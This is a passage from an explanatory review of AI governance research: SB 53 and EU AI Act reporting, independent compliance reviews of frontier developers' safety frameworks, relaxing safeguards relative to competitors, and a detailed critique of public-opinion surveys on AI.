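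**Internal deployment.** A company can use a powerful model to write code or do research for months before the public sees it. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use. This covers part of what the 2023 statement asked for, but the law doesn't treat internal use the same as a public release. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades companies on safety, includes a company survey with three questions on internal deployments and six on external testing before release.

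**Notifying governments.** The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. This requirement is closer to the survey's statement on registering large training runs with a government (1.06) than to a warning before release. Both laws thus partly require practices that the experts had supported only mildly. Neither law requires an outside audit before release, which all but one of the experts supported.

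### Checking companies against their own frameworks

Much of Dreksler's later work concerns how outsiders could know whether companies keep their promises. Homewood, Dreksler and their co-authors propose compliance reviews, in which an independent reviewer checks whether a company follows its own safety framework. In the least ambitious of their three versions, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads documents such as organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most ambitious, the accountants and domain experts examine internal reports, staff practice and technical systems every twelve months. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

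The case for such reviews rests largely on evidence from other industries, where studies have found that employees perform better when they expect an audit. Reviews can also create security risks. During a compliance review, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration and later used it to reach data held by the bank Capital One. A reviewer at an AI company might see how it protects its model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Homewood and colleagues suggest logging which files reviewers open and limiting what each reviewer can see. At the lowest level, a company could fail the review and announce only that it had taken place, which would give the public little assurance.

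Even a thorough compliance review doesn't assess whether the framework is any good, which Homewood and colleagues leave to a separate "adequacy review". The audits in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) would go further than compliance and verify developers' claims about safety and security. Several co-authors work at organisations that test AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They know the practical difficulties, but such organisations would also be natural candidates to do the auditing.

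### Risk measured against competitors

A company can also lower its safeguards while still following its framework. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that, in October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks measured the risk of their models partly against competitors' models. Anthropic and OpenAI said they might relax their safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable protection. OpenAI added that it would do so only if this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it would stay more protective than the rival, and that it would announce the change.

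The reasoning is that an attacker can use the least protected model, so strict safeguards elsewhere prevent little harm. Williams and colleagues answer that many harms grow with the number of users. Suppose two companies each handle 100 million conversations, and one conversation in a million goes badly with strict safeguards and three in a million with weak ones. With one strict company and one lax one, 400 conversations go badly. If the strict company loosens its safeguards so that two in a million go badly, still fewer than at its rival, the total rises to 500.

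The comparison is also hard to make. Companies don't publish all their safeguards, and they struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company that overrates a rival's model, or underrates the rival's safeguards, could lower its own protections without good reason, and others could then use that company as their new baseline. Williams and colleagues conclude that the approach should not become a best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

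## What the public thinks: the 2023 survey and the 2025 review

A few months before the expert survey, Dreksler led a much larger survey of the public. In January and February 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, 4,000 people in the US and 9,350 in ten European countries answered questions about AI. The results published so far, in *Preliminary Survey Results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, April 2023), cover only one question, which asked how far people agreed that AI "is a technology that requires careful management".

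Two polling companies ran the survey, YouGov in the US and Deltapoll in France, Germany, Greece, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain, Sweden and the UK. The US sample included 775 people who had also answered a 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe. The team dropped anyone who failed both attention checks, which removed 11% of the European respondents. YouGov weighted the US answers by age, gender, race, education, region and past presidential vote. The European weights used only age and gender within each country and the country's population size, so they did not correct for education.

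| Survey | Agree | Of whom "totally agree" | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | 83% | 52% | 12% |
| US, 2023 | 91% | 71% | About 6% |
| EU, 2017 (28 countries) | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| Europe, 2023 (10 countries) | 92% | 68% | Little changed |

The percentages in the third column are shares of all respondents.

### How much agreement grew

Dreksler and her co-authors conclude that there is an "increasingly strong consensus" for managing AI carefully. They concede in a footnote that the question "invites consent". Few people would disagree that a powerful technology needs careful management, and the question had no neutral option, so anyone without a firm view had to agree, disagree or answer "don't know". They argue that because the wording stayed the same, a bias that inflates agreement in both years should not create a rise between them.

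That defence is weaker for the US than it looks, because fewer Americans said "don't know" in 2023. If everyone who stopped saying it agreed instead, they would account for six points of the eight-point rise in agreement. Among people who gave an opinion, agreement rose only from about 94% (83 out of 88) to 97% (91 out of 94), though it had little room to rise further.

The rise in strong agreement is more convincing. Even if all six points had moved from "don't know" to "totally agree", 13 points of the 19-point rise would remain. Among people with an opinion, the share who totally agreed rose from about 59% to 76%.

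In Europe the share of "don't know" answers barely moved, so it can't explain the increase there. But the two European surveys also differ in wording. The 2017 figures come from Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, which asked about "robots and artificial intelligence" together. In an experiment reported in *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter on their 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe randomly assigned Americans to a statement about AI, robots or both, and the answers did not differ significantly. The mention of robots is therefore unlikely to explain much of the European change either, although the experiment covered only Americans.

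The mix of countries slightly affects the comparison. In 2017, agreement ranged from 75% in Romania to 96% in the Netherlands, according to *Appendix C* of the same work. Weighting the 2017 answers from the ten countries in Dreksler's survey by their approximate populations gives about 89% agreement and 54% total agreement. On this like-for-like basis, agreement in Europe rose by about three percentage points and total agreement by about 14.

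So strong agreement grew in both the US and Europe, while overall agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise. It is less clear what people were agreeing to, since someone who wants a ban on advanced AI and someone who wants companies to regulate themselves could both totally agree that AI requires careful management.

Dreksler and colleagues promised a full report, including results for the 775 Americans who answered in both 2018 and 2023, but neither the report nor those results seem to have come out. The results could show whether the people who said "don't know" in 2018 were the ones who agreed in 2023, or whether people who already agreed had come to feel more strongly.

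### The 2025 review

In January 2025 GovAI published a much broader overview of other people's surveys, by Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* It focuses on North America and Europe, especially the US and the UK, and most of its figures date from 2023 or earlier. The team did not search the literature systematically, and they call their conclusions "early insights". They have six main findings:

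| Finding | Example |
|---|---|
| More people know about AI and use it, though unevenly | 33% of US adults had heard a lot about AI in August 2023, up from 26% in December 2022 |
| Feelings are mixed and may lean towards concern | 28% of British adults saw more risks than benefits, 14% more benefits and 43% an equal amount |
| Job losses are a prominent worry, but more for society than for oneself | In May 2023, 64% of UK adults expected automation to destroy more jobs than it creates, while 14% worried about its impact on their current job |
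| People want AI governed but have limited trust in those who would do it | 18% of UK adults had confidence in tech companies to develop AI responsibly, and 69% had little or none in the government's ability to regulate it |
| Countries and groups differ | 78% of people in China, but 35% in the US, thought AI products have more benefits than drawbacks |
| Attitudes depend on the use | 72% of Americans accepted missiles that find their own targets if a human authorises the strike, and 17% if no human does |

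The finding about feelings is the least secure, because the results depend on the question asked. In May 2023 YouGov found that 35% of UK adults were pessimistic about AI's overall impact and 19% were optimistic. In the same month the Office for National Statistics asked people to rate AI's impact on society from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive), and 41% answered above the midpoint and 27% below it. The review reports both results and concludes only that the public "may be" more concerned than optimistic.

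The review also helps interpret the 91% who wanted careful management. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) asked 3,524 US adults in May 2021 separately whether AI should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it. Support for regulation was far lower than for careful management, though it still outweighed opposition. For most specific uses, such as self-driving cars and predictive policing, a little under half supported regulation and many were undecided. A majority supported it only for autonomous weapons.

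The same team surveyed 425 students finishing a master's-level AI course, most of whom already worked in technical jobs. The students supported careful management more strongly than the public did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, but were no keener on government regulation. People don't treat the two phrases as the same thing, and a Monmouth University poll also suggests this. In January 2023, the month Dreksler's survey began, Monmouth asked Americans about a federal agency for AI similar to the one that approves medicines, and 55% were in favour and 41% against. Citing the 91% as support for such an agency would greatly overstate that support.

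### What AI SHARE shows about the surveys

For the review, the team also examined how researchers conduct such surveys. They used AI SHARE, a database that the Governance and Responsible AI Lab at Purdue University built with other universities. It holds 1,872 questions from 218 English-language studies published between 2014 and 2023. Of those studies, 189 surveyed the general public.

Of 112 studies for which the review reports the sampling method, only 18% used probability samples, drawn at random from the population. Another 39% recruited people online and used quotas or weights to make them resemble the population, and 43% recruited online without quotas or weights. About three quarters of the questions went only to people in the Global North, and fewer than a tenth only to people in the Global South. Most researchers asked what people believe or think (88%), and few asked about feelings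 (4%) or behaviour (7%). Only 17% of publications came with raw data.

Only 11% of the questions offered a "don't know" option, and leaving it out can change the results considerably. In Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 US survey, 12% of respondents chose "don't know" on the question about careful management. If the option had not been offered and those respondents had divided like everybody else, agreement would have been about 94%, and the 2023 survey would have shown almost no change.

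These figures describe academic research better than opinion polls, because academic publications, including working papers, supplied 174 of the 189 public surveys in the database. Many of the review's most striking percentages come from polling companies and official statistics. The finding that only 18% of surveys used probability samples may not apply to those polls, nor may the finding that only 11% of questions had a "don't know" option.

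### Extinction and other threats

In 2023, YouGov polled about 1,000 registered US voters for the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank, and half said they were very or extremely concerned about AI causing human extinction. But when Public First (2023), a British polling company, asked 2,052 US adults about several global threats in March 2023, only 22% were very worried about AI. In the same poll, 28% saw a real risk that AI could cause a breakdown of civilisation in the next fifty years, a smaller share than for any other threat on the list, which included nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic. In a parallel UK poll, the figures for AI were even lower, at 14% and 20%.

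The two US results are compatible, because a person who is asked to rate threats one at a time can be extremely concerned about all of them. If 80% of voters were very concerned about nuclear war, 70% about a pandemic and 50% about AI, AI would rank last even though half of voters were very concerned about it. There was a similar pattern within the voter poll. Of the seven AI risks that the review lists from it, extinction drew the least concern, well behind the hacking of personal data (81%) and the creation of a bioweapon (75%).

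Dreksler and colleagues point out that "concerned" is also ambiguous. It can mean that people expect something to happen, or only that they think it would be terrible if it did. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance, as the median AI researcher did in 2023, could reasonably be extremely concerned about it and still think a pandemic far more likely. The polls also covered different outcomes, including extinction and the breakdown of civilisation.

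Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey measured the likelihood and severity of global risks separately. It described a global risk as an event that could cause significant harm to at least 10% of the world's population, and each respondent judged five of fifteen risks. On average, respondents gave harmful consequences of AI a 45% chance of happening within ten years, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest of the fifteen. They rated their impact at 2.29 on average, on a scale where 2 is moderate and 3 is severe, and only the failure to address climate change scored lower.

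But 45% is a very high probability for harm on that scale. The fifteen averages add up to 841%, which means that respondents collectively expected about eight of these global disasters within a decade. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people may have tended to choose the middle answer, 40–60%, and warn against taking the likelihoods literally. The ranking is more informative than the percentages, because that tendency would affect every risk on the list. The 2023 polls are likewise decent evidence that Americans then worried less about AI than about war or pandemics, but they don't reliably show that half of Americans expected extinction or feared it in daily life.

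### What the team recommends

Much of the review's advice is about measuring opinion better. Dreksler and colleagues want governments and other funders to pay for surveys that repeat the same questions for years, and suggest adding AI questions to established projects such as the European Social Survey. They advise researchers to test whether their questions measure what they are meant to, combine several questions into one score, offer "don't know" options and share their data. They also call for more surveys outside North America and Europe, and for systematic reviews to replace their own. The review advises readers to look at all the answers to a question, not just the figure in the headline, and not to assume that an opinion predicts how people vote or what they use.

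In their April 2025 Brookings article, Dreksler and colleagues repeat the call for long-running surveys with standard questions. Since the public trusts neither companies nor governments to handle AI alone, they argue that regulation will probably need several kinds of organisation and more expertise within government. They cite an October 2022 survey in which 70% of people across several countries supported joint regulation by industry, government and existing regulators. However, 67% supported regulation by government and existing regulators without industry, so the survey is only weak evidence that people prefer joint regulation. Dreksler and colleagues also suggest international rules as an option, but note that 58% of UK adults doubted that countries could work together effectively on AI safety.

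The recommendation to repeat questions is the most important one, and the review's own predictions show why.

### Whether concern has risen since

Dreksler and colleagues predicted in January 2025 that concern about AI would increase in the coming years, as people heard more about it and felt its effects on their lives and jobs. They also thought that AI "may" become more politicised, which was a possibility and not a firm forecast. A few pollsters have asked the same question often enough to test the prediction about concern:

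| Question | Earlier figure | Before the prediction | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (August 2023) | 52% (August 2026) |
| British adults worried that their type of work will be automated (YouGov) | 18% (2019) | 25% (2024) | 28% (early 2025) |
| US adults worried about the same (YouGov) | 23% (2021) | 33% (2024) | 31% (early 2025) |

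On the question asked by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, nearly all the rise in concern came before the prediction. In August 2026, Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park 2026) reported that about half of Americans were more concerned than excited. TechSpot's *Pew survey* gave the exact figure as 52%, the same as three years earlier. Pew's question records which feeling is stronger but not how strong it is, so someone who went from slightly uneasy to alarmed would give the same answer both times. Concern may therefore have deepened, but the unchanged figure is not evidence that it did.

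YouGov's figures on work are also mixed. Worry rose by three points in Britain and fell by two in the US, and changes that small could be noise. The figures end in early 2025, only weeks after the prediction, so they provide little evidence for or against it.

In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by NORC and the Associated Press, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). A single poll can't show whether that share has grown.

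Opinion has changed most clearly among young adults. The review found that younger people tended to view AI more favourably than older people. In January 2023, for example, 27% of Americans aged 18 to 34 thought AI would do more harm than good, compared with 51% of those over 55. McClain (2026) reported for Pew, in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, that by June 2026 young adults had become the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain, but the order of the age groups has reversed. Park also found concern rising among young adults, particularly about jobs. The prediction was therefore right about young adults, even though the national figure did not move.

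There is less evidence from the EU. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, several of them in Europe, and found that more people were concerned than excited about AI. More people also trusted their own country or the EU to regulate AI than trusted the US or China. However, the survey can't show a trend without an earlier one that asked the same question in the same countries.

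It is harder to tell whether AI has become a party issue. American voters were already divided over regulation in July 2023, when 71% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans favoured a federal agency for AI in a poll for the AI Policy Institute. But the gap was smaller over President Biden's executive order on AI that October, which 78% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported, and the gap over regulation had halved among the local officials in Hatz and colleagues' survey. Republicans were the more worried party in 2021, when 45% of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 31% of Democrats. In the UK, Conservative and Labour supporters gave almost the same answers.

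The national totals from 2026 can't show whether American parties have since moved apart. If the parties were the same size, an overall figure of 52% could mean 52% in each, or 70% in one and 34% in the other. A proper test would compare the parties' answers to the same questions in 2023 and 2026, treating concern and regulation separately, because the party that worried more about AI was also less keen to regulate it.
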